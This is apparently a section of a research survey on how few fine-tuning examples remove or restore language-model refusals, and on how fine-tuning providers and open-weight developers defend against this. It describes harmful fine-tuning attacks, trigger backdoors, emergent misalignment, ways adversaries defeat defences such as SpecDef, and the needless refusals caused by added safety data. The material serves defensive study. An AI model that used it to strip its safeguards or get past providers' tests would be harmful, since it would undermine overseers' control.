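Tests of mathematics, database queries and general knowledge wouldn't reveal this, since hardly any of their questions look dangerous. A test that could reveal it would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test, but Ponkshe and colleagues used one, XSTest, to check their own models.

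Some signs suggest that the risk is real. When Zhang and colleagues moved the weights directly along the refusal directions, a correction of 1.0 to 1.2 times the standard size worked well, but a larger one made the model reject harmless queries. Adding more safety examples also lowered performance on the database task without making the model much safer. In one recovery by Guo and colleagues, accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 10.6 percentage points, though scores on two other tests barely changed.

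The wording of the refusals also suggests that the repaired model may have learned a new, blunter refusal instead of recovering the old one. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues print, the original Llama model declines a dangerous request and explains the legal and physical risks. The repaired model gives a short refusal that ends with an instruction to follow safety guidelines, much like the sentence in its one training example. One sample can't settle this, but comparing how original and repaired models word their refusals across the whole test set would show how much of the earlier behavior survived.

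## Comparing the theoretical bounds with the measured counts

Zhang and colleagues restored refusals with one training example, and Microsoft reported removing them with one prompt. A dataset can't get any smaller, which suggests that the example count has stopped being informative. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an experiment overturns a behavior with $k$ examples, the teaching dimension for that learner and that goal is at most $k$.
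2. Experiments have brought $k$ down to one.
3. No change takes fewer than one example.

The teaching dimension is then exactly one for the learners in those experiments, so it gives no way to rank two of those models or two defences. The weak point is the claim that experiments have overturned the behavior with one example, because a prompt is not always a single example.

### What a successful experiment proves

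Liu and Zhu find a teaching dimension by proving a lower bound and constructing a dataset that matches it. An experiment on a language model gives only an upper bound on the number of examples needed. Results also vary between random seeds, so one successful run with $k$ examples shows that $k$ can be enough, but not that it reliably is.

The bound holds only for the goal that the experiment reached. Ten examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo past a threshold of 0.8, so its teaching dimension for that goal is at most ten. If the goal were compliance with every request, the same run would have failed and would give no upper bound. Exact goals can require many more examples even for simple learners, such as the SVM that needed nine examples to learn exact weights but only one to make the right decisions. A threshold on an average rate is an even looser goal, so theorems about exact weights are not the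 right comparison for the measured counts.

Some linear theories give a large number for decisions, though. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) proves that teaching a linear perceptron its decision boundary takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, the number of weights. This perceptron has zero loss on any example it classifies correctly and no penalty on its weights, so its training objective doesn't favor any one boundary that fits the data. The teacher therefore has to provide enough examples to determine the boundary in every direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, that would take billions of examples. Since ten were enough in practice, this can't be a good description of fine-tuning. Gradient descent settles on one particular solution near its starting point, and an attacker doesn't need to teach the whole boundary.

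The claim that every change takes at least one example is nearly true by definition. Liu and Zhu's learner needs no examples only if the target is what the penalty alone would produce. For a fine-tuned model, this means the starting weights already meet the goal. Mistral 7B answered 23.6% of harmful requests before any harmful training, so with $\phi$ at 0.2 its count is zero. The count can't be zero if $\phi$ is at or above the original rate.

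### One prompt can supply many examples

In supervised fine-tuning, an example is a prompt with a fixed response. In reinforcement learning, the researcher supplies a prompt and a way to score responses, and the model writes the responses. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) studies a minimal version with one training question, one new response in each round, and a reward of 0 or 1. After 500 rounds the dataset still contains one question, but the model has trained on up to 500 different responses. The single-problem mathematics experiment described earlier also generated about a million responses in a thousand steps.

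Microsoft's result, which TechInformed reports for fifteen models, including some designed for reasoning, is a count of prompts and may understate the amount of training data in the same way. The smallest dataset that overturned refusals in the supervised experiments described earlier had ten examples, so the teaching dimension in those cases is between one and ten. The evidence for a count of one is clearer for restoring refusals, which Zhang and colleagues did in four open models with one prompt and one fixed response.

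A minimum between one and ten examples still leaves little room for ranking models. But that minimum applies to the best possible dataset, and researchers can also compare models on the same unoptimized examples. On Qi and colleagues' data, Llama-2 needed fifty examples to pass the threshold that GPT-3.5 Turbo passed with ten. This difference may come from the training methods as much as from the models.

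The one-prompt results come from models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the repair experiments used models with up to 70 billion. Much larger models might behave differently, but there is little reason to expect them to need more examples. Liu and Zhu's counts don't depend on the number of weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that, in experiments on mathematics, larger models reached 95% of their best performance with smaller updates.

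### Attempts to prove a lower bound

Showing that a model is above the floor of one example requires a proof that no dataset below a certain size can overturn its behavior. There seems to be no proven lower bound above one for a language model under ordinary fine-tuning. The closest results mostly concern training time, like the fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues, or apply to much simpler networks.

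One approach uses the linear approximation described earlier to treat training as a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used it to study why a model with 100 million or more parameters can learn from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting. In experiments on 14 language tasks, training often followed the kernel description when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. This helps explain how a few examples can be enough, but it doesn't give a minimum number.

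The distance bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues can be turned into a minimum. Written out in full, it is

$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta_0\rVert \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y\rVert\;\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the most that the outputs on the training set can change per unit of movement in the weights, and $\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y\rVert$ is the initial error over the whole set. Suppose that each example's output changes by at most $G$ per unit and starts with an error of at most $E$. With $n$ examples, the two factors are then at most $G\sqrt{n}$ and $E\sqrt{n}$. If the nearest weights that overturn the behavior are a distance $\Delta$ away, the teacher needs

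$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2GE}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

This rearrangement is an original calculation. With $\Delta = 5$, $G = E = 1$ and no penalty, the last factor becomes $1/t$. A training time of 0.1 then requires at least 25 examples, and a training time of 1 requires at least three. At a training time of 10, the formula gives a minimum of 0.25, which even a single example satisfies.

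Nobody can yet evaluate this formula for a chat model, because that requires knowing the distance to the nearest weights that overturn the behavior and proving a limit on $G$ for all the weights in between. The bound also assumes a squared loss summed over examples. Language models don't normally use squared loss, and if training averages the loss instead of summing it, $n$ cancels out, as it did for the anchored learner.

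Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, extend teaching theory to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input. They show that the training of a network with a single attention layer comes to match that of a learner covered by earlier teaching theory. Their teacher picks the examples on which the network's output is furthest from the target, which cut fine-tuning time for language models by 13%. Their definition of the best dataset includes a penalty for each example, but they analyze the speed of learning and don't establish how few examples would be enough.

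For small networks that also train on clean data, there is a proved minimum well above one example. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate an interval for each weight that contains every value an attacker could produce by changing up to $n$ examples per batch. They then work out the worst behavior of any network within those intervals. If that behavior is acceptable, no attack of that size can succeed.

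In one test, they fine-tuned the dense layer of a small classifier of eye scans to recognize an additional disease, using batches of 6,000 images. Their method guaranteed that accuracy would stay above that of the original classifier unless an attacker mislabeled about 600 images in each batch. An attacker might need to mislabel more than that, because the intervals allow combinations of weights that no real attack could produce. But the guarantee relies on the thousands of correctly labeled images that remain in each batch, and a teacher who supplies the entire dataset need not include any. The intervals also widen as networks get deeper, and the method often needs larger batches or fewer passes than usual to give a useful guarantee.

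Information theory offers a different kind of bound. If a dataset has to single out one of $M$ possible outcomes and each example can carry at most $b$ bits, then

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2 M}{b}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 100-token response can carry up to about 1,660 bits. If the model can already both refuse and comply, choosing between them takes one bit. The bound is therefore one example, and would be the same even if the change took a thousand bits.

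Useful changes to a model can be this small. Morris and colleagues report that training only 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes (208 bits), raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 76% to 91%. Another table in the same paper shows a rise from 88.2% to 91.8%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the setup. They used reinforcement learning; supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. They suggest that supervised training doesn't separate the features of a response that matter from irrelevant details, and so uses up capacity on those details. A response may therefore contain enough information to produce a change even when gradient descent fails to extract it.

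### Three gaps between theory and experiment

The theoretical bounds and the measured counts differ in how well the teacher chooses examples, what kind of learner is involved, and whether the effort of finding the examples is included, and each difference needs separate evidence.

On the scale of 1,000 risk scores, random sampling took 750 times as many examples as the best teacher needed. For language models, the ratio depends on where the random examples come from. With $\phi$ at 0.5, ten harmful examples overturned GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals but 14,624 ordinary ones did not, so harmful data was more than a thousand times as efficient. Choosing better harmful examples could reduce the count at most tenfold in this case, because at least one example is needed.

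The repair experiments give a more direct measurement. Zhang and colleagues tried 14 refusal examples, one at a time, on a damaged Llama 2 model. The eleven examples about particular kinds of harm left an average rate of 7.4%, compared with at most 0.3% for the three general ones. How much the choice of example matters depends on the target rate, since all 14 examples achieve a rate below 20% but only four achieve one below 1%.

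It isn't clear whether a deep network needs more or fewer examples than its linear approximation. The one-direction learner described earlier could not keep its other abilities, but fine-tuned chat models mostly do. A deep network may need more examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or its richer features may let it generalize from fewer.

A measured count of one is weak evidence for the linear theory, because almost any theory in which the learner generalizes broadly predicts a number close to one. A stronger test would be to train a chat model and its linear approximation on the same data and compare their refusal rates after every step. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues made comparisons of this kind for text classification, but not for refusals.

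A teaching dimension counts the examples in the final dataset but not the effort of finding them. The count of one for Zhang and colleagues' repair, for instance, excludes the work of choosing that example. For the linear learners that Bharti and colleagues study, finding a smallest set is NP-hard in the worst case.

In practice, people can accept somewhat less effective examples in exchange for a faster search. The method Suya and colleagues used on linear classifiers retrains the model every time it adds a point. On the handwritten digits, adding two copies of each point at a time cut the search time by about half, and the success rate fell by at most 0.7% with the same total number of points. Someone with plenty of data and little computing power would readily make that trade, but a count of the smallest possible dataset would not reflect it.

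### Measures that still separate models

Zhu and colleagues describe teaching as minimizing a chosen quantity while keeping the learner close enough to the target. The teaching dimension is the special case in which that quantity is the number of examples. Other quantities can be used instead, and some still differ between models whose safety behavior one example can overturn.

We compare the linear learner that starts 5 units from the boundary with one that starts 50 units away. Both train without a penalty on one compliant example of length 2, with a learning rate of 0.1. We treat each learner's score as the log-odds that it refuses, so the surprisal of the compliant answer in bits is $-\log_2 \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$.

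| Measure | Starts 5 units away | Starts 50 units away |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 1 | 1 |
| Update steps until the decision reverses | 26 | 251 |
| Distance moved | 5.2 | 50.2 |
| Surprise of the example | 14 bits | 144 bits |
| Computing cost | 26 example-steps | 251 example-steps |

The example count is the same for both learners, but every other measure differs by a factor of about ten. All of these measures have problems.

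The number of update steps depends on the learning rate. If the rate is ten times higher, the more distant learner also reverses after 26 steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, found the same dependence when they measured how quickly an 8-billion-parameter Llama model relearned hazardous biology knowledge that various defences had suppressed. At the lowest learning rate, the test of one defence ended after 120 steps with most of the knowledge restored. The test of another ended after 510 steps, apparently the longest run allowed, with very little restored. At a higher rate, the two tests ended after 23 and 66 steps, and both defences had failed. A step count is a meaningful measure of resistance only if the tester has looked for the learning rate that makes it smallest.

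Distance in weight space doesn't depend on the learning rate in this simple case, but a deep network may move much farther than the minimum. The number of steps and the distance also depend on how a model stores its policy. Rosati and colleagues show that rescaling a model's weight matrices, and adding layers to compensate, can make training much slower without changing the model's outputs, so two models that answer every prompt identically can need very different numbers of steps.

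The surprise in bits depends only on the model's probabilities, so it avoids that problem, and calculating it requires no training. It is the initial fine-tuning loss in a different unit. But it measures only how unlikely the model is to give one particular answer. If refusals of different requests were stored separately, overcoming a 144-bit refusal might not change any other answer.

Computing cost is the closest measure to what an attacker or a developer pays. It also covers failed attempts and the search for examples, if people report them. But it falls as hardware improves and rises with model size even if the safety behavior is no stronger.

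We can apply these measures to the repair of Llama 2 7B, which took one example and ten passes. Each pass over a single example is one update, so the repair took ten steps. The refusal in the example is about a dozen tokens long, so it could carry at most about 200 bits, and choosing it from 256 candidates adds 8 more. Instead of a distance, we have Zhang and colleagues' finding that about 20 directions were enough when they moved the weights directly. In a test on a model damaged by ordinary fine-tuning, the repair added 0.02 GPU-hours, or 72 seconds on one GPU, presumably not counting the search for the example.

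Most of these numbers would be similar for the other Llama 2 models in the study, which also recovered within ten passes regardless of their size or the number of harmful examples. To find differences between them, researchers would have to record the exact step at which the harmful compliance rate crosses a threshold. The models are easier to tell apart by how much computation they need, because each step takes roughly ten times as much with 70 billion parameters as with 7 billion.

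It also distinguishes between methods that give the same result. In the test where the repair took 0.02 GPU-hours, one other method reduced the harmful compliance rate to 0.0%, but it used 2.45 GPU-hours, more than a hundred times as many.

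## Defences when the developer runs the fine-tuning

A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the dataset, and the developer who runs the service controls the learner. The developer can add examples, change the loss, reject data, and test or retrain the model before the customer gets to use it. The earlier lower bound on added examples makes it possible to compare these options. Suppose the developer adds a set $S$ of safety examples, anchors the weights with strength $\lambda$, and accepts only examples from a permitted set $P$. To bring the learner to compliant weights $\theta^*$, the customer then needs

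$$n \;\ge\; \frac{L_S(\theta^*) - L_S(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert\theta^*-\theta_0\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2\right)}{\max_{(x,y) \in P}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta^*; x, y)\,]}$$

for any rival weights $\theta$, where $L_S$ is the total loss on the safety examples. Mixing in safety data raises the first part of the numerator, and a stronger anchor raises the second. Screening lowers the denominator, which is the most that one permitted example can favor the compliant weights. Testing and repair leave the bound alone and deal with the model that comes out of training.

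### Mixing safety data back in

In the one-direction illustration, $N$ refusals in the training set raised the number of compliant examples needed from 3 to $N + 3$. But researchers usually add safety data as a share of the customer's dataset, and in the illustration this does almost nothing. If the developer adds $pn$ refusals to $n$ compliant examples, the refusals cancel $pn$ of them and the rest have to overcome the anchor, so the decision reverses when

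$$n > \frac{2.5}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is 2.6 when $p$ is 3% and 2.8 when $p$ is 10%, so three examples are still enough. Every dataset fails only when there is one refusal for each of the customer's examples. This is an original calculation, and it assumes that a refusal and a compliant answer have equally strong, opposite effects, which may be wrong for a real model.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, gave a base version of Llama 2 7B their own chat and safety training, which brought its harmfulness score to 3.33%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the score to 64.00%. When they added ten safety examples to those 100, the score rose only to 44.33%, so the safety data helped but most of the damage remained.

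The idea that a small share of safety examples is enough goes back to 2023 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, in which about 3% made models much safer. With 2,000 safety examples, the most they tried, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts. Their models had no earlier refusal training, and the ordinary examples contained nothing meant to discourage refusals. The study therefore measures how much data it takes to teach refusals alongside another task, which is easier than preserving them when a customer is trying to remove them.

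*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) later tested which safety examples to add. It first compared four kinds, 50 examples at a time. Refusals of harmful requests worked best, ahead of safe but helpful replies to such requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. The bound suggests that this is because a compliant model fits a refusal of a harmful request worse than it fits the other kinds. The paper then compared refusals spread evenly across categories of harm with a random sample from the same pool. The table gives the share of harmful requests, disguised to get past refusals, that drew an unsafe answer from Llama 2 7B after training on 20,000 ordinary examples.

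| Safety examples added | Random sample | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58%. Interpolating between the rows, 100 chosen examples did as well as about 130 random ones, and 150 did as well as about 200, so careful selection reduced the data needed by roughly a quarter. This reduction is useful but small compared with those in teaching theory, probably because the random pool was already mostly sensible safety examples. The paper's abstract reports a 41% drop in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. The drop matches the result for 100 examples, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%.

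Needless refusals again increased with the number of safety examples. This is a problem for small fine-tuning jobs. If a customer uploads 50 examples and the developer adds 1,000 refusals, refusals make up 95% of the training set, and the customer may get a model that refuses too often to be useful.

The developer can get around this by putting a secret phrase before each added safety example and before every request once the model is in use. The phrase acts as a backdoor that the developer plants for a good purpose. The customer's data never contains the phrase, so training on that data doesn't directly oppose what the model learns to do when the phrase is present. When Hsiung and colleagues tried this against the 100 harmful examples, the score was 27.33%, compared with 44.33% for plain mixing. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score was 3.67% with the phrase and 21.67% with plain mixing.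 The protection depends on the phrase staying secret and on the developer running the model.

### When the safety data resembles the task

The developer also chooses the data for the original safety training, before customers fine-tune the model. Hsiung and colleagues tested whether the similarity between this data and the later fine-tuning data matters. They trained versions of Llama 2 7B on different sets of 5,000 safety examples: those most similar to the later data, those least similar, or a random selection. Before the later fine-tuning, the models had almost the same harmfulness, between 6.67% and 7.00%.

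| Later fine-tuning data | Similar safety data | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| Alpaca with 3% safety examples | 27.67% | 23.00% | 17.33% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% |
| 100 harmful examples with 10 safety examples | 46.67% | 45.00% | 40.67% |

The researchers think that a model whose safety training covered only a narrow range of text, close to the later task, overfits more easily. Another possible explanation comes from the linear illustration, in which a training example at 90 degrees to the refusal direction would not move the weights along that direction. If refusals depend on features that the task doesn't use, ordinary training should disturb them less. Harmful examples resemble the refused requests in any case, so dissimilar safety data should give little protection against them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples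 alone did slightly more damage to the models trained on dissimilar safety data.

The effect is not firmly established. Every score is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a test of about 300 requests, with a sampling error of around five points either way. With sets of 1,000 safety examples, the scores after Alpaca were 48.33% for similar data, 56.33% for random data and 45.33% for dissimilar data, although random data would be expected to fall between the other two. The most convincing result for ordinary data is the gap of about ten points with 3% safety examples. A developer could use the effect by keeping several safety-trained versions of a model and starting each job from the one whose safety data is least like the customer's.

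### Holding the model near its anchor

A uniform anchor loose enough to allow useful fine-tuning may also be too loose to protect refusals. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 examples and reports improvements from fine-tuning on 50 to 100. A service that can teach a useful task with 50 examples must let them move the weights a fair distance, which may be far enough to overturn refusals as well. Limits on the learning rate or the number of passes through the data have the same problem.

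A useful anchor has to be selective, holding back the changes that matter for safety and allowing the rest. The constraint on the first words of responses does this by position. In simplified form, the developer minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \lambda_t \, d_{i,t}(\theta),$$

where $d_{i,t}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for token $t$ of example $i$ have moved from those of the safety-trained model. The strength $\lambda_t$ is large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. The customer's data can then change most of a response freely, while the choice between refusing and complying stays close to where it was.

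Zhang and colleagues compared this method, ConstrainedSFT, with seven others on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned to turn questions into database queries. The extra time is the time added to standard fine-tuning.

| Method | What the developer does | Harmful compliance | Database task | General knowledge | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.0% | 14.9 | 45.81 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.78 | – |
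| Vaccine | Simulates harmful changes during safety training | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.10 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | Trains on safety data during fine-tuning | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.58 | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign | Adds safety data with a secret phrase | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.19 | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | Limits changes to the first tokens | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.26 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | Adjusts training token by token with a safety signal | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.70 | 2.45 |
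| Antidote | Removes weights linked to harm afterwards | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.13 | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | Resets some weights to their safety-trained values | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.94 | 1.33 |
| One-shot repair | Trains on one refusal afterwards | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.76 | 0.02 |

ConstrainedSFT and DirectionAlign both keep part of the model close to its anchor. They scored better on safety and on both measures of ability than Lisa and BackdoorAlign, which rely on added safety data. The database examples were harmless, so the table measures protection only against accidental damage. A method that does well here could still fail against a customer who uploads harmful examples. The researchers may also have tuned one-shot repair, their own method, more carefully than its rivals.

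A constraint on first words also can't be expected to prevent emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to questions that the model never refused.

### Screening the data

Filtering is less effective when a few harmful examples are enough to overturn a safety behavior. Suppose ten are enough to overturn refusals, and the provider deletes every example its filter flags. The filter then has to catch more than 90% of the harmful examples in a dataset that contains 100 of them, and more than 99% in a dataset that contains 1,000.

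The provider could instead reject the whole job if the filter flags anything. A filter that catches each harmful example half the time would then let a set of ten through only about once in a thousand attempts if its mistakes were independent, but a filter that misses one example tends to miss others like it. The rule would also reject honest customers. If the filter wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand, a clean dataset of 10,000 examples will get ten flags on average and will almost always be rejected. To keep these customers, the provider would have to tolerate about ten flags, and ten harmful examples are enough for an attack.

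False alarms seem to annoy customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers complain that the service rejected training files they consider clean, without explaining why. Nobody outside the company can check how many of these complaints are justified.

The UK AI Security Institute study *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) found that checking training examples one by one has a basic limit, because harmless-looking data can still teach harmful behavior.

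### Tracing harm through gradients

If the text of an example doesn't reveal the harm, its effect on the weights might. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$, and $g_h$ the gradient for some harmful response. A small step of size $\eta$ that makes the harmful response more likely changes the weights by $-\eta g_h$, and the loss on $z$ falls by approximately

$$\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta - \eta g_h; z) \approx \eta\, \langle g_z, g_h \rangle.$$

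The left-hand side has the same form as the denominator of the bound, with slightly more harmful weights as the target. A provider would therefore most want to remove examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful responses.

In October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues made this practical for large datasets in *Follow the Gradient* by compressing the gradients and computing them only for the last four blocks of the network. They tested it on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. For each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples, they measured how similar its gradient was to the gradients of the model's own misaligned answers. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

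| Model computing the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

The 0.865 score shows that the harm leaves a trace that is hard to see in the code itself. But a provider screening a new job has only the model from before training, and with that model the method did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Getting the 0.865 score also requires misaligned answers from the finished model, and a provider who has those already knows that something went wrong. The method can therefore help find the cause of a problem afterwards, but it couldn't have prevented the problem in this experiment.

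Even at 0.865, a filter that caught most of the insecure examples would also discard many secure ones. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, catching 90% of the insecure examples would mean discarding about 39% of the secure ones, and catching 99% would mean discarding about 78%.

The method did better as a filter for ordinary data. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public mix for training chat models, against a set of known unsafe answers and removed the 20% that matched most closely. They measured how often an automated attack, which rewords harmful requests to get past refusals, succeeded against models trained on the rest. The rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen 3 1.7B and from 11.7% to 7.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. When a language model chose the 20% by reading the texts, the rates were 47.3% and 8.7%.

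This filter is also crude. It removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant to teach safe behavior, presumably because refusals and harmful answers respond to the same kinds of request. Removing 40% of the whole mix instead of 20% canceled the benefit for the one model the researchers tried it on. The filter is practical for a developer with a million examples, who can lose 190,000 of them for a modest gain in safety, but not for a customer with only 50.

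### Testing the finished model

A developer can test a fine-tuned model without knowing how many examples it takes to overturn a safety behavior, because the test directly measures how often the model complies with harmful requests. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. This should catch a model that has openly stopped refusing, but it can't be expected to catch behavior that appears only after a trigger or in situations the test doesn't cover.

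Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much a more flexible test adds. Their auditor, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests of its own design. It audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each. With the threshold set so that 1% of audits of benign models raised an alarm, the full auditor detected 56.2% of the harmful cases, compared with 19.4% for a standard benchmark of harmful requests alone.

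These figures rest on few benign models, with 100 benign audits in each configuration, so a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full auditor's detection rate dropped to 6.2%, while a version with fewer tools still detected 45.3%. Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals and the auditor sometimes noticed this.

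At a large service, most alarms would be false. If one job in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 jobs the auditor would detect 56 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A provider could use the alarms to choose which jobs a person reviews, but blocking every flagged job would mostly block honest customers. An auditor that used a newer model than Claude Sonnet 4 would probably do better.

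### Repairing every model

Because one refusal can restore a model's safety behavior so easily, a provider could repair every model after fine-tuning without having to identify which customers mean harm. Honest customers would lose little performance on their tasks. When Zhang and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into the database task, Llama 3 8B answered 96.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and none after repair, while its score on the task fell from 97.3% to 97.1%.

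Repair only brings a model back to roughly its original level of safety. Mistral 7B, which was never very strict, still answered 17.0% of harmful requests after repair in the same test.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired models that had learned to comply mainly when a trigger was present. The repair example didn't contain the trigger, yet compliance when the trigger was present fell from 92.7% to 0.0% in Llama 3 and from 82.4% to 18.2% in Mistral. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of trigger. A provider who doesn't know the trigger also can't check whether the repair worked.

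After the repair, the provider also cannot tell a customer who uploaded harmful data from one who uploaded recipes, unless it tested the model beforehand. Repair might also fail to fix emergent misalignment, since models with that problem often haven't lost their refusals.

The developer would have to repair the model after every round of training. OpenAI's service lets customers fine-tune a model again after an earlier job, and it saves usable copies from the last three passes through the training data, which would also need repair. Repairing after each round matters more if a repaired model's safety behavior is easier to overturn than the original's, as in the linear illustration.

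### What providers do

Published policies rely mainly on screening and testing. OpenAI also sets a minimum of ten examples per job, but this is no safeguard, since ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If a model fails the safety tests, the customer receives a message naming the categories it failed. Results can vary for the same data. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a model failed the tests even though an earlier one trained on the same dataset with the same settings had passed. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem.

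Microsoft describes a similar arrangement in an older version of its Azure documentation. The service screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Neither company mentions mixing in safety data, anchoring the weights or repairing the model in its documentation, though they may do some of this without announcing it.

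OpenAI's policy will soon matter less, because the company is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days have been unable to create new fine-tuning jobs since July 2, 2026. The last customers will lose that option on January 6, 2027, and on January 14 the company will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including all their fine-tuned versions. According to the blog of Tessl, a software company, Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI in 2026, and Anthropic offered fine-tuning of Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

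Other services give the customer more control over training. Thinking Machines Lab's customers write their own training loops, so the company can't rely on changing the loss or adding safety data. It can still screen the data it receives, and it can test or repair the finished model if the customer runs it on the company's servers.

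## Defences when the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can leave out the safety examples, drop the anchor, and skip the tests and the repair. The bound for a fine-tuning service then no longer sets a minimum. The developer can only act before release, by preparing the weights to slow harmful training or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Researchers call a model tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive a given amount of harmful training.

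### Slowing training down

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues set out a theory of how a developer might slow training. It builds on classical results about gradient-based methods. Let $L$ be the largest curvature of the fine-tuning loss, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope changes as the weights move. For a convex loss, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss after about

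$$k = \lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert\,\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\varepsilon}}$$

steps. With a distance of 5, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 70 steps. It becomes about 700 if the target is ten times as far away, or if the curvature is a hundred times as large.

High curvature in one direction can slow training in others because it limits the learning rate. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 towards the harmful target and 10 in an unrelated direction. A learning rate of 0.1 is stable, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the target, so seven steps cover about half the original distance. If the unrelated direction has a curvature of 10,000 instead, the learning rate has to be around 0.0001, because a much larger one would make each step overshoot further than the last. Covering half the distance then takes about 6,900 steps.

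Rosati and colleagues focus on curvature because they reject two other options, trapping training in a bad local minimum and moving the weights far from any harmful target. Bad minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and easy for noisy training to escape. Pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance did not work. Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's largest curvature has a lower bound that depends on the largest singular values of its weight matrices. A developer can raise these singular values without changing the model's answers.

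Their method, SpecDef, does this in a few layers. It changed the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five standard tests by at most one point. At a high enough setting, every attempt to teach the model hazardous biology broke its general language ability before it had learned any. To keep harmful training from removing refusals in any run, the setting had to be a hundred times as high. A serious drawback is that SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons to download its weights.

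It also fails against an opponent who understands it. Rosati and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions about the network, that the opponent can restore fast training with an amount of computation that grows linearly with model size. The proof covers any defence that works only by slowing convergence. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, the opponent needed a model 4 times as large as the defended one, and only 10 times as large when the defence was made a hundred times stronger. In the slowest case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The researchers therefore recommend such methods against accidents and casual misuse, but not against determined adversaries.

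Even where it works, slower training raises the number of steps, not the number of distinct examples.

### Testing defences against determined opponents

In the relearning experiment mentioned earlier, Rosati and colleagues tested nine defences that developers apply after pretraining. In the hardest setting, all nine defended models reached 60% on a test of hazardous biology after an average of 20 to 66 steps, compared with 10 for an undefended model.

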